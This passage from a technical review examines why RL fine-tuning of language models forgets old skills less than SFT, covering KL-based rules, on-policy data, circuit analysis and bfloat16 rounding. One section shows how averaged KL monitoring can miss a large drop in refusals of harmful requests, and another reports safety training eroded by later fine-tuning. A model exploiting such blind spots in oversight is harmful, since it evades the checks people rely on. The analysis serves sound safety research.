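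1–0 REINFORCE preserved old skills about as well as GRPO, and SimPO forgot about as much as SFT. The two on-policy methods also reached the same accuracy at a much smaller KL. This suggests that the advantage comes from on-policy data, with no clear role for negative examples. The comparison is weaker evidence about negative examples in fixed data sets, because SimPO's wrong answers came from another model, and penalising a mistake the model would never make differs from penalising its own.

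### Why a model's own answers keep it close

Shenfeld and colleagues support this result with a lemma about rejection sampling, which means drawing answers from a model and discarding the wrong ones. If p is the model's distribution over answers, the distribution left after filtering has the smallest KL(q‖p) of any distribution q that is always correct.

Suppose the starting model gives answer A with probability 0.5, B with 0.1 and C with 0.4, and that A and B are correct. Filtering removes C and leaves A with 5/6 and B with 1/6. Both have become 1/0.6 times as likely as before, so

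KL(new‖starting) = log(1/0.6) ≈ 0.51 nats,

where a nat is the unit of KL with natural logarithms. A model that always gives A is also perfectly accurate, at a distance of log(1/0.5) ≈ 0.69. One that always gives B is at log(1/0.1) ≈ 2.30. The reward doesn't distinguish between these models. But if the written solution in an SFT data set happens to be B, SFT drives the model towards the most distant of the three.

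The proof of the lemma splits the distance of any always-correct distribution q into two parts:

KL(q‖p) = −log(starting success rate) + KL(q‖filtered distribution).

For B alone, this is 0.51 + 1.79 = 2.30. The first part is the minimum for any method that makes the model accurate, and it is larger for harder tasks. It is 0.51 when the starting success rate is 60%, but 4.6 when the rate is 1%. If the starting model almost never solves a task, even the closest solution is far from that model, so the lemma gives no reason to expect little forgetting.

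The theorem extends this to training by treating policy-gradient learning as a repeated cycle of filtering the current model's answers and refitting the model to those that remain. Under certain conditions, the cycle converges to the policy with the smallest KL(trained‖starting) among the always-correct policies the model can represent. One condition is that the representable policies form an exponential family of distributions. Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that neural networks don't generally satisfy this condition.

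Another condition is that each refit is nearly exact, with errors that add up to a finite total. Real policy-gradient training takes a small step instead of refitting, which changes the result. Suppose A, B and C each have one adjustable score, a softmax converts the scores to probabilities, and training follows the gradient of expected reward in small steps. A's score rises faster than B's because the model samples A more often. By the time C has dropped to 1%, A has about 96% and B about 3%, rather than the five-to-one split that filtering gives. KL(trained‖starting) is then 0.56. It would be 0.46 for a model with C at 1% and the five-to-one split, and 2.16 for an SFT model that gives B 98% of the time and A and C 1% each. In this example, RL ends far closer to the starting model than SFT on B does, but its KL is above the minimum because it favours the answer that was already most common.

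The theorem doesn't quite explain the experimental result, because it is about minimising KL(trained‖starting), whereas the best predictor of forgetting was KL(starting‖trained). The starting model gives C 40% of the time, so KL(starting‖trained) is infinite for a trained model that never gives C. If the trained models still give C 1% of the time, it is 1.18 for the five-to-one split, 1.28 after policy-gradient steps and 3.20 for SFT on B. Both directions of KL rank these three models in the same order, but this isn't proven to hold in a large network.

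A larger gap is that the lemma and the theorem cover only answers to the new task's prompts, not the old tasks. Shenfeld and colleagues say they have no mechanistic account of why a larger shift on the new task disrupts old knowledge, and suggest interference between representations or limited capacity as possible causes. In their toy network, they compared the weight update at each training step with the direction that would most increase the error on clothing, the old task. Steps that produced a larger KL change on digits tended to point more in that direction. This is the same gradient overlap that makes an update on one prompt affect others, measured here between two tasks. The correlation fits the rule, but it doesn't explain why the overlap should grow with KL.

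### How fresh the answers have to be

The lemma suggests that running SFT on the starting model's own correct answers to the training prompts could replace RL and take less compute. In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) tested this method, which they called Self-SFT, on four instruction-tuned Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They trained each model on instruction following, general knowledge or the number puzzle Countdown, then tested it on the other tasks, maths and two sets of safety prompts.

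After self-SFT on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on general knowledge, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct lost an average of 34.6 points on the other tasks, compared with 0.3 points under GRPO. Although the training answers came from the starting model, the trained model ended up far from it, with a KL(starting‖trained) of 39.3, against 4.1 for GRPO. A likely reason is that the data set holds at most five answers per prompt. SFT keeps raising the probability of those answers, and nothing pulls the model back towards the many others it could have given. A lower learning rate reduced the forgetting, but the model then fell short of the target accuracy even with more passes over the data.

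SFT can also limit forgetting with answers that aren't completely fresh. In Iterative-SFT, the model writes new answers at the start of each pass over the prompts, and SFT trains on the correct ones. On two Qwen models, this matched or beat the accuracy of ordinary SFT, with mild forgetting or none. Chen and colleagues also ran SFT on answers saved during a GRPO run. The models improved slightly less than with GRPO and forgot slightly more. Shenfeld and colleagues found something similar in the toy task when they trained a network to copy an RL-trained one.

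These results support the importance of on-policy data, but they fit the KL rule less well. Across the 1- and 1.5-billion-parameter models, the three tasks and the three methods, the correlation between KL(starting‖trained) and forgetting was 0.52. GRPO had the smallest KL and the least forgetting in every case, but between the two kinds of SFT, a larger KL did not always mean more forgetting. For Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct trained on MMLU, Self-SFT had a KL of 3.0 and lost 14.0 points, while SFT on another model's answers had a KL of 9.2 and lost 11.9. Chen and colleagues estimated KL from only 100 examples, and pooling different tasks makes a single curve less likely, so the 0.52 isn't directly comparable with Shenfeld and colleagues' fits.

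After SFT on another model's answers, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gained 10.4 points on Countdown but lost 29.2 points elsewhere. After GRPO, it gained 29.2 points on Countdown and lost nothing elsewhere. A judge also compared the models' replies in ordinary conversation with GPT-4's. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct won 41.6% of these comparisons before training on Countdown, 42.0% after GRPO and 0.0% after SFT. A score of zero suggests that the SFT model was replying to everything in an unsuitable form, so the score may exaggerate how much the model had lost.

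### Old and new peaks

Chen and colleagues' theory of why on-policy training protects old skills is based on the trained model's distance from an ideal target distribution, whereas RL's Razor is based on its distance from the starting model. SFT minimises KL(target‖trained), which becomes large if the trained model gives very low probability to outputs that are likely under the target. RL with a KL penalty minimises KL(trained‖target), which becomes large if the model often produces outputs that are very unlikely under the target. Researchers call the first objective mode-covering and the second mode-seeking, where a mode is a peak in the distribution. One might expect a mode-seeking objective to make RL lose old skills, since the model can concentrate on one peak of the target and miss the rest.

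In a simulation, RL forgot more than SFT only when the model had a single peak, and the difference was small. The target had an old peak, representing existing knowledge, and a new peak, representing the new task. The single-peaked model was a bell curve that started on the old peak. By the time its overlap with the new peak had risen by 0.9, on a scale from 0 to 1, its overlap with the old peak had fallen by 0.70 with RL and 0.64 with SFT.

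The order reversed, and RL forgot less, when the model had two bell curves, one near the old peak and one between the peaks. SFT, trained only on data from the new peak, stretched the second curve to cover that data and took probability away from the first, which reduced overlap with the old peak by 0.12. RL moved the second curve to the new peak and left the first largely unchanged. Chen and colleagues argue that a language model resembles this two-curve case because it has many kinds of behaviour. RL also began to forget when they moved the new peak further away.

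Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training*, turned the two-peak picture into theorems. Let the model put weight β on the old peak and 1−β on the new one, and let the target put weight α on the old peak. Assume that the peaks don't overlap and that the model already has both shapes exactly right, so that only β can change. SFT on new data then has the loss

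KL(new data‖model) = log(1/(1−β)).

At β = 0.75 the loss is 1.39, and it falls to zero only when β is zero. The best SFT solution therefore discards the old peak completely, even though the model had a perfect copy of it. The corresponding RL loss is

KL(model‖target) = β·log(β/α) + (1−β)·log((1−β)/(1−α)),

which is zero only at β = α, where the model keeps as much of the old behaviour as the target does.

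If the old and new peaks overlap, RL can also distort the shape of the old peak, because some old answers look as though they could belong to the new one. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan bound this distortion by a term proportional to exp(−δ²/8), where δ is the distance between the peaks in standard deviations. That factor is about 0.14 at δ = 4 and 0.0003 at δ = 8, so RL should barely distort the old behaviour when the new behaviour is very different.

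The comparison between the two losses is uneven, though, because the RL target includes the old behaviour by assumption and the SFT data include none of it. When Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan mix a fraction λ of old examples into the SFT data, the best β becomes λ and SFT no longer wipes out the old peak. Much of the difference in their theorems therefore comes from the targets, and less of it comes from the direction of KL than the comparison suggests. RLVR without a KL penalty has no target of this kind, because any policy that always earns the reward is optimal.

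Both peaks also represent answers the model might sample during training. But in maths training, the old skills mostly belong to other prompts, so a model working on algebra never samples a letter of complaint. The picture explains how a model could keep several ways of answering the same prompt. Applying it to unrelated prompts requires the further assumption that the network keeps old and new skills as separate as the two curves.

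### Reward variance and negative examples

In *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training*, Lai, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, a model that handles images as well as text, on seven visual question-answering tasks in sequence. By the end, accuracy on each task had fallen from its best level by an average of 10.4 points with SFT and 2.3 points with GRPO. The score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, fell from 47.5 to 30.6 with SFT and rose to 48.3 with GRPO. SFT on all seven tasks at once still lowered the MMLU-Pro score to 33.2, so training on the tasks in sequence wasn't the main cause of the drop.

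This comparison is less well controlled than the one in RL's Razor. The learning rate was ten times higher for SFT than for RL, and GRPO learned some tasks less well than SFT. On PathVQA, a set of questions about medical images, GRPO reached a final accuracy of 41.3% and SFT reached 62.2%.

The 2025 version of the paper attributes RL's advantage to the variance of the reward. Lai and colleagues define the forgetting risk of an update as its squared size, with extra weight on directions to which the old tasks are sensitive. They then derive that, on average,

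risk of an RL update ≈ variance of the reward × risk of an SFT update.

If each reward is 0 or 1 and the success rate is p, the reward variance is p(1−p), which is at most 0.25. On this account, an RL update carries at most a quarter of the risk of an SFT update.

The argument has several weaknesses. The formula makes the risk rise with the variance, since the factor is 0.25 at a success rate of 50% and 0.09 at 90%. This contradicts Lai and colleagues' interpretation that the formula damps updates on uncertain prompts, where the variance is high. GRPO's division by the standard deviation also cancels the variance factor, because it makes the average squared advantage 1 for any group with both right and wrong answers. RLOO, a related algorithm that skips this division, caused nearly as much forgetting as GRPO in the same experiments (2.1 points against 2.3). Finally, the formula covers only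 one update, and a method that takes smaller steps may need more of them.

In the dispute over negative examples, Shenfeld and colleagues describe Lai and colleagues as attributing RL's lower forgetting to learning from wrong answers. The 2025 version of Lai and colleagues' paper bases the argument on variance in the reward, but the two explanations are related, because wrong answers have a negative advantage only when the reward varies.

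Removing the negative advantages tests both versions of the idea. If correct answers have a weight of 1 and wrong ones a weight of 0, the risk factor becomes p instead of p(1−p). On a prompt the model solves 90% of the time, that is 0.9 instead of 0.09, so forgetting should increase sharply. In the chemistry runs of RL's Razor, it did not. Chen and colleagues found a similar result with plain REINFORCE, which multiplies each answer's gradient by its raw reward. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gained 11.9 points on Countdown with REINFORCE, about as much as with SFT, but lost nothing on other tasks.

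Negative advantages may still help, mostly with learning the new task. REINFORCE learned less than GRPO on every task in that comparison, sometimes by a wide margin. On Countdown, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gained 7.5 points with REINFORCE and 60.4 with GRPO. After training on instruction following, the same model lost 7.7 points on other tasks with REINFORCE and 3.4 with GRPO, compared with 27.8 with SFT. Penalising wrong answers therefore accounts for at most a small part of the difference in forgetting between reinforcement learning and SFT.

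### Whether RL needs a KL penalty

Experiments mostly count against the simplest explanation of why RL stays close to the starting model, which is that a KL penalty keeps it there. RL's Razor found little forgetting in language models trained without the penalty. When Chen and colleagues removed it from GRPO, the balance between gains on the trained task and losses on other tasks stayed about the same, except in Llama models trained on instruction following.

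Lai and colleagues found that final accuracy over the seven visual tasks was 60.0% with the penalty and 59.5% without it. But without the penalty, training became unstable on the last three tasks and they had to restart it several times from the previous task's checkpoint, so the 59.5% describes only the attempts that worked. The penalty also mattered outside the trained tasks. On POPE, which tests whether a model reports objects that aren't in a picture, the starting model scored 86.6 when it reasoned before answering. GRPO raised this to 88.5 with the penalty and lowered it to 74.2 without it. When the models answered directly, the one trained without the penalty did better than the starting model, so it did worse only when it reasoned first.

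In Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan's theory, the penalty matters more because it puts the old behaviour into the RL target. They also analyse TTT-Discover, an on-policy method whose objective gives extra weight to the highest rewards. In their model, this method loses the peak that represents the old behaviour if the pull towards a reference model is too weak. Sampling from the current model therefore doesn't protect old behaviour under every objective.

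These findings are compatible if on-policy sampling keeps the model close enough to its starting point when it can already solve part of the task and the run is fairly short. Most of the experiments meet both conditions. The penalty would then matter more on tasks with a low starting success rate, in long sequences of tasks, or with objectives that reward concentration on a few answers. No experiment here varies these conditions separately. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports severe forgetting under standard RL on a newer and more varied set of multimodal reasoning tasks, so the protection has limits.

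## When does closeness to the starting model fail to protect behaviour?

Most of the evidence that RL protects old skills comes from models that learned a single new task, or a series of tasks from older data sets. Lai and colleagues used seven data sets released two to seven years before the model they trained. Its pretraining data may have included similar material, which could make those skills easier to keep. Luo and colleagues therefore repeated the test with newer and less familiar tasks.

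### Forgetting over a sequence of recent tasks

The five image-based reasoning tasks came from data sets released between May and October 2025. Qwen3-VL models with 2, 4 and 8 billion parameters learned them in a fixed order: medical images, finding the shortest route, maths with diagrams, jigsaw puzzles and financial charts. The table gives the 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy on the first four tasks, just after training on each one and at the end of the sequence. It leaves out financial charts because no later training could make the model forget them. GSPO is a variant of GRPO that clips whole answers instead of single tokens. Neither RL method used a KL penalty in these runs.

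| Task | SFT | GRPO | GSPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical images | 74.2 → 52.1 | 71.0 → 60.6 | 69.3 → 58.4 |
| Shortest route | 72.8 → 5.7 | 46.1 → 15.3 | 85.9 → 43.2 |
| Maths with diagrams | 46.8 → 37.4 | 61.4 → 56.2 | 61.5 → 48.8 |
| Jigsaw puzzles | 85.5 → 71.8 | 74.5 → 66.5 | 87.8 → 83.3 |
| Average fall | 28.1 | 13.6 | 17.7 |

The route-finding task accounts for more than half of the loss under each method. With GRPO, accuracy on this task fell from 46.1% to 11.0% after the model trained on the next task, maths. The starting model had scored 20.8% with the same prompt, so maths training erased all the accuracy the model had gained on route-finding and some of what it had at the start.

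The average score on 11 image benchmarks outside the sequence also fell, from 59.5 to 53.1 with GRPO, 50.9 with GSPO and 44.9 with SFT. The 2- and 8-billion-parameter models lost between four and six points with RL. Luo and colleagues cite a 2026 study of visual classification by Lou and colleagues that also found some forgetting under RL.

The RL models still forgot less than the SFT models. But the SFT models learned to answer directly while the RL models reasoned first, so the gap may not be due only to the training method.

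### KL on old prompts and KL on new ones

Shenfeld and colleagues' rule predicts forgetting from KL on the new task's prompts. Luo and colleagues argue that the KL has to be small on the old task's prompts, and that KL on the new ones is a good substitute only when the two sets of prompts are similar. They support this with a bound. Take a model that has learned an old task and then trains on a new one. Its average reward on the old task changes by at most

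B · √( (H/2) · K ).

B is the largest possible difference in reward between two answers to the same prompt, and H is the maximum length of an answer in tokens. K is the mean per-token KL(before‖after), where "before" and "after" are the model before and after training on the new task. The mean is taken over answers sampled from the "before" model on the old task's prompts.

The proof first bounds the change in average reward by B times the total variation between the old and new distributions over answers. Pinsker's inequality then bounds this total variation by √(KL/2), where KL is measured over whole answers. That KL is the sum of the KLs at each token, which comes to H·K.

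With answers of 1,000 tokens and a KL of 0.001 per token, the KL of a whole answer is 1, and the bound is √0.5, or about 0.71, of the full reward range. If the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, accuracy could fall by up to 71 percentage points. At 0.002 per token, the bound covers the full range and so excludes no outcome. Guaranteeing a loss of no more than five points would require a KL of at most 0.000005 per token.

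Losses nearly this large are possible. Suppose the starting model always opens with the right method, the trained model does so only 37% of the time, and the probabilities of all later tokens stay the same. The KL at the first token is log(1/0.37), or about 1, which is an average of 0.001 per token over 1,000 tokens. If the right method always succeeds and the wrong one always fails, accuracy drops from 100% to 37%.

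The experiments only partly support the argument. GRPO's usual KL penalty applies to the new task's prompts, so if the argument is right, it should do little to protect performance on old tasks. With the penalty, the average fall on earlier tasks shrank from 13.6 to 8.2 points in the 4-billion-parameter model, and from 14.5 to 8.1 in the smallest model. The penalty therefore gave some protection, although the models also learned less and so had less accuracy to lose. Average accuracy at the end of the sequence was higher with the penalty than without it in the 4-billion-parameter model (52.2% against 48.5%), but lower in the smallest (42.3% against 44.3%).

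Luo and colleagues then tried to keep KL low on old prompts without storing any old data. Their method, Continual Policy Optimization, penalises changes to the weights that moved most during earlier tasks. Adding it to GSPO raised the 4-billion-parameter model's final accuracy from 55.9% to 67.3% and greatly reduced KL on the earlier tasks' prompts. Protecting the same number of randomly chosen weights gave only 56.2%. These results fit their explanation, but holding certain weights in place could reduce both the KL and the forgetting without one causing the other. A more direct test would plot forgetting against both kinds of KL over many runs, as Shenfeld and colleagues did for KL on the new task.

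### What an average can miss

The bound is loose for long answers because averaging over tokens dilutes any change that depends on only a few of them. Changes of character often depend on a few tokens, since a model's opening words may determine whether it refuses a request, admits a mistake or flatters the user.

Suppose that training lowers a model's refusal rate on harmful requests from 98% to 60%, and that nothing else about its refusals or its compliant replies changes. KL(starting‖trained) for a whole reply is then

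0.98·log(0.98/0.60) + 0.02·log(0.02/0.40) ≈ 0.42.

Over a 300-token reply, that is 0.0014 per token. If harmful requests make up 1% of the test prompts and the model treats the other 99% as before, the average across all prompts falls to 0.000014 per token. Someone monitoring that average would conclude that the model had hardly changed.

The choice of KL direction can also hide a change. Suppose a model makes a reckless suggestion in one reply in a million before training and one in twenty afterwards. KL(starting‖trained) is only about 0.05 per reply, because almost none of the starting model's replies are reckless, while KL(trained‖starting) is about 0.49. KL(starting‖trained), which predicted forgetting slightly better in RL's Razor, is therefore less sensitive to new behaviour. Emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of bad answers leads to broadly harmful behaviour,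 is a change of this kind.

Averages over benchmarks lose information in the same way. GRPO lowered the average score on Luo and colleagues' 11 outside benchmarks by 6.4 points, but this combines a gain of 8.2 points on MathVista, a test of visual maths, with a loss of 20.7 points on RealWorldQA, a test of questions about everyday scenes.

A change in safety may not show up in capability scores. Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting*, used GRPO to train a Mistral model to refuse harmful requests, then used SFT to train it on school maths. Afterwards the model refused far fewer harmful requests, but its average score on three capability benchmarks dropped by less than two points. MMLU fell from 54.9 to 54.1, IFEval rose from 34.4 to 38.0, and the coding test HumanEval fell from 32.3 to 24.4.

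### Equal distances and unequal losses

KL tracks the loss of safety to some extent. Sabbaghi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models of 3 to 32 billion parameters, along with Mistral, to be safe, then fine-tuned them on school maths. They varied the learning rate and training length, and updated either all the weights or only a small set of added ones. Safety and helpfulness scores both fell as per-token KL from the safety-trained model grew, and helpfulness collapsed at around 0.3. Their theory uses KL(trained‖starting). Larger models lost less at the same KL, so a given KL doesn't correspond to a fixed amount of damage.

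The way a model acquired its safety also affects how much it loses. Sabbaghi and colleagues prepared a second group of models with a modified GRPO that they call Fine-tuning Robust Policy Optimization (FRPO). Ordinary GRPO maximises the average reward of the current policy. FRPO maximises the lowest average reward that any policy within a set KL of the current one could have. For small distances, that worst case is roughly

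average reward − √( 2ρ · variance of the reward ),

where ρ is the allowed KL(trained‖starting) for a whole answer. Compare two models with an average safety reward of 0.9. One earns 0.9 on every answer, so its variance is zero and no reshuffling of its existing answers can lower the average. The other earns 1 on 90% of its answers and 0 on the rest, which gives a variance of 0.09. With ρ = 0.1, its worst case is about 0.77, because later training can make the bad answers more common without moving the model far.

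Across 48 combinations of SFT settings, Mistral models prepared with FRPO stayed safer than those prepared with GRPO at similar KL. FRPO also preserved maths skills better. Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 73.0% on a set of 500 competition problems whether it was trained with GRPO or FRPO. After SFT on code, both versions reached about 62% on a coding benchmark, but the GRPO version's maths score fell to 42.3%, while the best FRPO version's fell only to 64.5%.

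All of that later training was SFT. In another experiment, Sabbaghi and colleagues used GRPO to make the safe Mistral models more helpful, with scores from a learned reward model (so this was RL, but not RLVR). The models wrote longer replies, gave more detail when they answered harmful requests, and all became less safe. The researchers tuned the KL penalty to keep every model at roughly the same distance from its base policy, but some of the FRPO models kept more of their safety than the GRPO model. Those FRPO models also gained slightly less helpfulness, so part of the difference is a trade-off between the two goals.

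The new task's prompts can matter too, even when the starting model is the same. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (Liang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) proves this for a linear classifier that answers each prompt with one token. Each prompt is a vector, and the right answer is positive if the prompt's component along a fixed direction u is above zero, and negative otherwise. Each answer has M possible wordings. The SFT teacher is always right but uses some wordings more often than others, while the RL reward accepts any wording of the right answer.

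Liang and colleagues split the weights of each wording into a part shared by all wordings of the same answer and a part specific to that wording. On any given prompt, SFT and RL push the shared parts in the same direction. They differ on the specific parts. If the model starts with no preference between wordings, RL with exact gradients leaves the specific parts at zero. The first SFT step moves them, on average, along u and also by

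(η/2) · (ρ(a) − 1/M) · μ,

where η is the learning rate, ρ(a) is how often the teacher uses wording a when that answer is right, and μ is the average of the new task's prompts. The proof takes μ to be at right angles to u, so it carries no information about which answer is correct.

Suppose the teacher expresses the positive answer as "yes" 90% of the time and "correct" 10% of the time, and splits the negative answer evenly between "no" and "wrong". The weights for "yes" then move by +0.2ημ and those for "correct" by −0.2ημ, while those for "no" and "wrong" don't move in that direction. "Yes" gains on prompts that point the same way as μ, and "correct" gains on prompts that point the opposite way. The classifier picks the highest-scoring wording, so the positive answer's score rises in both cases. If the negative answer was ahead by 0.05 on a prompt and the best positive wording gains 0.08,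 the classifier now gets that prompt wrong, even though every training example had the right answer.

Liang and colleagues prove that when a model has already mastered the old task, SFT causes errors on both tasks for at least a limited stretch of training. The proof requires that μ isn't zero and that the teacher's most common wording is more dominant for one answer than for the other. Under the same conditions, RL causes no errors. This may be how a shift in new answers damages old skills, which RL's Razor left unexplained.

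The same formula also shows why KL on the new task can be misleading. If μ is zero, the sideways drift disappears, but SFT can still teach the model to prefer "yes" to "correct". This increases the KL, yet the model can still do the old task as long as the remaining drift along u is small compared with the classifier's margin. A similar shift in wording can therefore be harmful or harmless, depending on which prompts produced it.

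The result for RL doesn't apply directly to language models, because they assign some wordings much higher probability than others before RL starts. GRPO can also raise a wording's probability by chance. For training on finite samples, Liang and colleagues prove only that the upper limit on unwanted drift is lower for RL than for SFT.

### Less forgetting at a larger KL

In *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026) report a clearer exception to the KL rule. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on science questions, first with SFT and then with a variant of GRPO. The RL model forgot less than the SFT model on tests of common sense, factual accuracy, instruction following and coding, even though its KL divergence from the starting model was larger.

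The researchers looked for an explanation in the model's circuits, the sets of internal components it relies on for particular tasks. Here the circuit consisted of attention heads, which carry information from one token to another. To find it, the researchers paired each chemistry question with an altered version, for example one about a different molecule. They then searched for a small set of heads whose activity on the altered question, when copied into the model's run on the original, was enough to make the model give the altered question's answer.

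The starting model's circuit contained 297 of its 576 attention heads. The RL model's circuit included about 68% of those 297 heads, and the SFT model's about 52%. The two methods preserved similar shares when the models had learned little of the new task, and the difference grew as scores on that task rose. Rojas Nunez and colleagues suggest that RL reuses existing circuits, while SFT concentrates the new task in a smaller group of specialised heads.

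The circuits are so large that much of the overlap could occur by chance. The SFT circuit had about 265 heads, and a random choice of 265 heads would include 46% of the starting circuit, compared with 51% for RL's 296 heads. The SFT overlap is therefore only slightly above chance, and the difference in circuit size accounts for about a third of the gap between the methods. It would help to know how closely two circuit searches on the same unchanged model agree. These circuits handle chemistry questions, so they aren't direct evidence about the common sense or coding skills that the SFT model lost.

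A bigger problem is that the RL run started from the SFT model, so the experiment measures what RL does after SFT and doesn't compare the two methods from the same starting point. If the SFT model had already dropped part of the circuit, RL must have restored some of it, which the researchers consider possible. Luo and colleagues cite earlier work in which RL recovered abilities that SFT had damaged. The study also covers only one model and one new task.

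Rojas Nunez and colleagues defined their KL as KL(starting‖trained) on prompts that test the old skills, so their result is as hard to reconcile with the view of Luo and colleagues, who want KL to be small on exactly those prompts, as with that of Shenfeld and colleagues. The result is still consistent with the bound, which only limits how much a model can lose at a given KL. For example, a model that rewords all its answers but gets just as many right has a large KL without having forgotten anything.

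### What the rule actually claims

Defenders of the KL rule can reply that most of this evidence doesn't test what Shenfeld and colleagues found, which was a correlation in models that had each learned one new task from a common starting point. They didn't claim that a small KL guarantees safety, that one curve fits every model, or that the curve still holds after five tasks in a row.

On this reading, Sabbaghi and colleagues' results are mostly compatible with the rule, since safety falls as KL grows and models with different starting points can have different curves. Rojas Nunez and colleagues measured KL on other prompts. Luo and colleagues describe RL's Razor as a claim about GRPO's KL penalty, but its experiments had no penalty, so the penalty's mixed results don't count against it. Luo and colleagues' own forgetting results could also fit the rule if the runs that forgot most also moved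 furthest on each new task.

The reply is weaker against a result from Chen and colleagues, who compared two kinds of SFT on the same model and task and found slightly more forgetting with the one that had the smaller KL. But they tested only one small model, and neither method was RL. A decisive test for RL would train one starting model in several ways until the runs reached the same KL on the new task, then compare what each had forgotten.

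The defence also makes the rule less useful. The rule was appealing because it let developers monitor forgetting without testing old skills. But if the curve must be refitted for each starting model and may not hold over a sequence of tasks, developers have to test old skills to fit it. The curve also describes average benchmark scores, so even a good fit wouldn't show whether maths training had made a model less willing to refuse a harmful request.

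## Do small, selective weight updates keep the change local?

KL divergence describes a model's outputs, but another explanation of why RL does so little damage is based on the weights. If RL changes only a small part of the network, the abilities that depend on the rest might remain intact.

In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) compared ten published models, trained with seven different algorithms, to their starting models. Training had changed between 4% and 32% of each model's weights, a range the paper rounds to 5–30%. SFT changed 85% to 94%. They suggest that this difference may be why RL preserves old abilities better. Only four of the ten models were trained with on-policy RL, which changed 14% to 32% of their weights. The other six were trained with methods such as DPO, which learn from a fixed set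 of answers.

The changes were spread across the layers, with a similar share of weights changed in almost every matrix. The exception was layer normalisation (small components that rescale the activations), where hardly any weights changed. An update's rank is the number of independent directions in which it can alter a matrix's output, and these updates had 99.2% to 99.8% of the maximum possible rank.

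Mukherjee and colleagues then repeated two of the training runs, one using DPO and the other using PRIME, an on-policy method that also scores the steps of the reasoning. This time, they updated only the weights that had changed in the original run. On 500 competition maths problems, the restricted PRIME model scored 72.2% and the unrestricted one 69.8%. The restricted and unrestricted models had the same value for 90.5% of their weights with PRIME and 94.0% with DPO.

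This agreement is weaker within the chosen set of weights than across the whole network. Weights outside the set kept their starting values in both models, so the 9.5% of weights that differ in the PRIME pair all lie inside it. If the set made up 23% of the network, as in the published PRIME model, about 40% of its weights ended up with different values in the two models.

Separate runs also tended to change the same weights. Two DPO runs with different random seeds each changed 36.7% of the weights, and each run changed about 60% of the weights that the other changed (36.7% expected by chance). In two runs with different seeds, data and algorithms, 59% of the weights changed by the run that changed fewer weights were also changed by the other run (23% expected by chance). These shared weights made up 33% of the weights that the other run changed (13% expected by chance).

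Mukherjee and colleagues attribute the sparsity mainly to training on answers the model was already likely to give, since such answers require little change. SFT on a model's own correct answers left 91% of the weights unchanged, while DPO on unfamiliar answers left only about 7% unchanged. A KL penalty made almost no difference: GRPO left 69.8% unchanged with it and 68.8% without it. But several of these comparisons rely on published models whose training settings differed in other ways, and the learning rate matters a great deal.

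### How rounding hides small steps

Most training software runs models in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format. Between one power of two and the next, bfloat16 has 128 evenly spaced values, so the gap between neighbouring values grows with the size of the weight. A weight of 0.02 lies between 1/64 and 1/32, where the gap is 1/64 divided by 128, or about 0.00012. Its stored value changes only once the weight has moved more than half a gap, about 0.00006.

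RL often uses a learning rate of about 0.000001. The usual optimiser, Adam, divides each weight's gradient by its recent typical size, so a step is rarely much larger than the learning rate, however large the gradient. A weight near 0.02 therefore needs about 60 steps in the same direction before its stored value changes. The number of steps depends on the size of the weight and on the learning rate:

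| Weight | Gap between bfloat16 values | Steps needed at 0.000001 | Steps needed at 0.00001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.00098 | about 490 | about 49 |
| 0.02 | 0.00012 | about 61 | about 6 |
| 0.002 | 0.000015 | 8 | 1 |
| 0.0002 | 0.00000095 | 1 | 1 |

If the software keeps its only copy of the weights in bfloat16, rounding erases steps that are too small. More often, it keeps a master copy in float32, a 32-bit format whose values near 0.02 are about 0.000000002 apart. Small steps add up in the master copy, which the software rounds to bfloat16 to run the model. The rounded weight moves to the next bfloat16 value after about 60 steps, unless steps in the other direction cancel them out.

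When Shenfeld and colleagues repeated their RL training in float32, the weight updates were no longer sparse, but the model performed identically. If that includes performance on the old tasks, sparsity can't explain why the model retained them.

*Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (Miahi and Belilovsky, 2026) reports the same cause in GRPO runs on five models from three families. At each step, about 99% of the weights received a training signal (a non-zero gradient), yet about 99% kept the same bfloat16 value. Far more weights change over a whole run, because different weights cross a rounding boundary at different times.

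This account also explains why RL's weight updates look sparser than SFT's. Learning rates above about 0.000005 made Miahi and Belilovsky's GRPO runs unstable, whereas SFT typically uses higher rates. On-policy data may still contribute to the sparsity, but testing this would require comparing RL and SFT at the same learning rate.

Weight changes too small to show up in bfloat16 can still alter behaviour. Gao and Gao (2026), in *bf16 Rounding Silently Discards Most RL Policy Updates*, trained Qwen3-1.7B on puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. A single training step at a learning rate of 0.000001 raised accuracy on 64 puzzles from 17% to 84% when the model generated answers with its float32 weights. With the bfloat16 copy, accuracy stayed at 19% for three steps. The jump is so large that it may be due more to a change in the form or length of the answers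 than to better logic, and another group should repeat the experiment.

Gao and Gao also report that a float32 checkpoint can score 12 to 50 points below its bfloat16 copy. Counting changed bfloat16 values would show no difference between the two models.

The rounding also affected learning. The copy that generated the training answers lagged 50 to 150 steps behind the master weights. Gao and Gao replaced ordinary rounding with a method that is correct on average, and they computed the training loss on the rounded copy. With these changes, accuracy was more than a point higher in 18 of 25 matched pairs of runs and more than a point lower in one. Shenfeld and colleagues' finding of identical performance may therefore not hold for every task.

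### The three-gate theory

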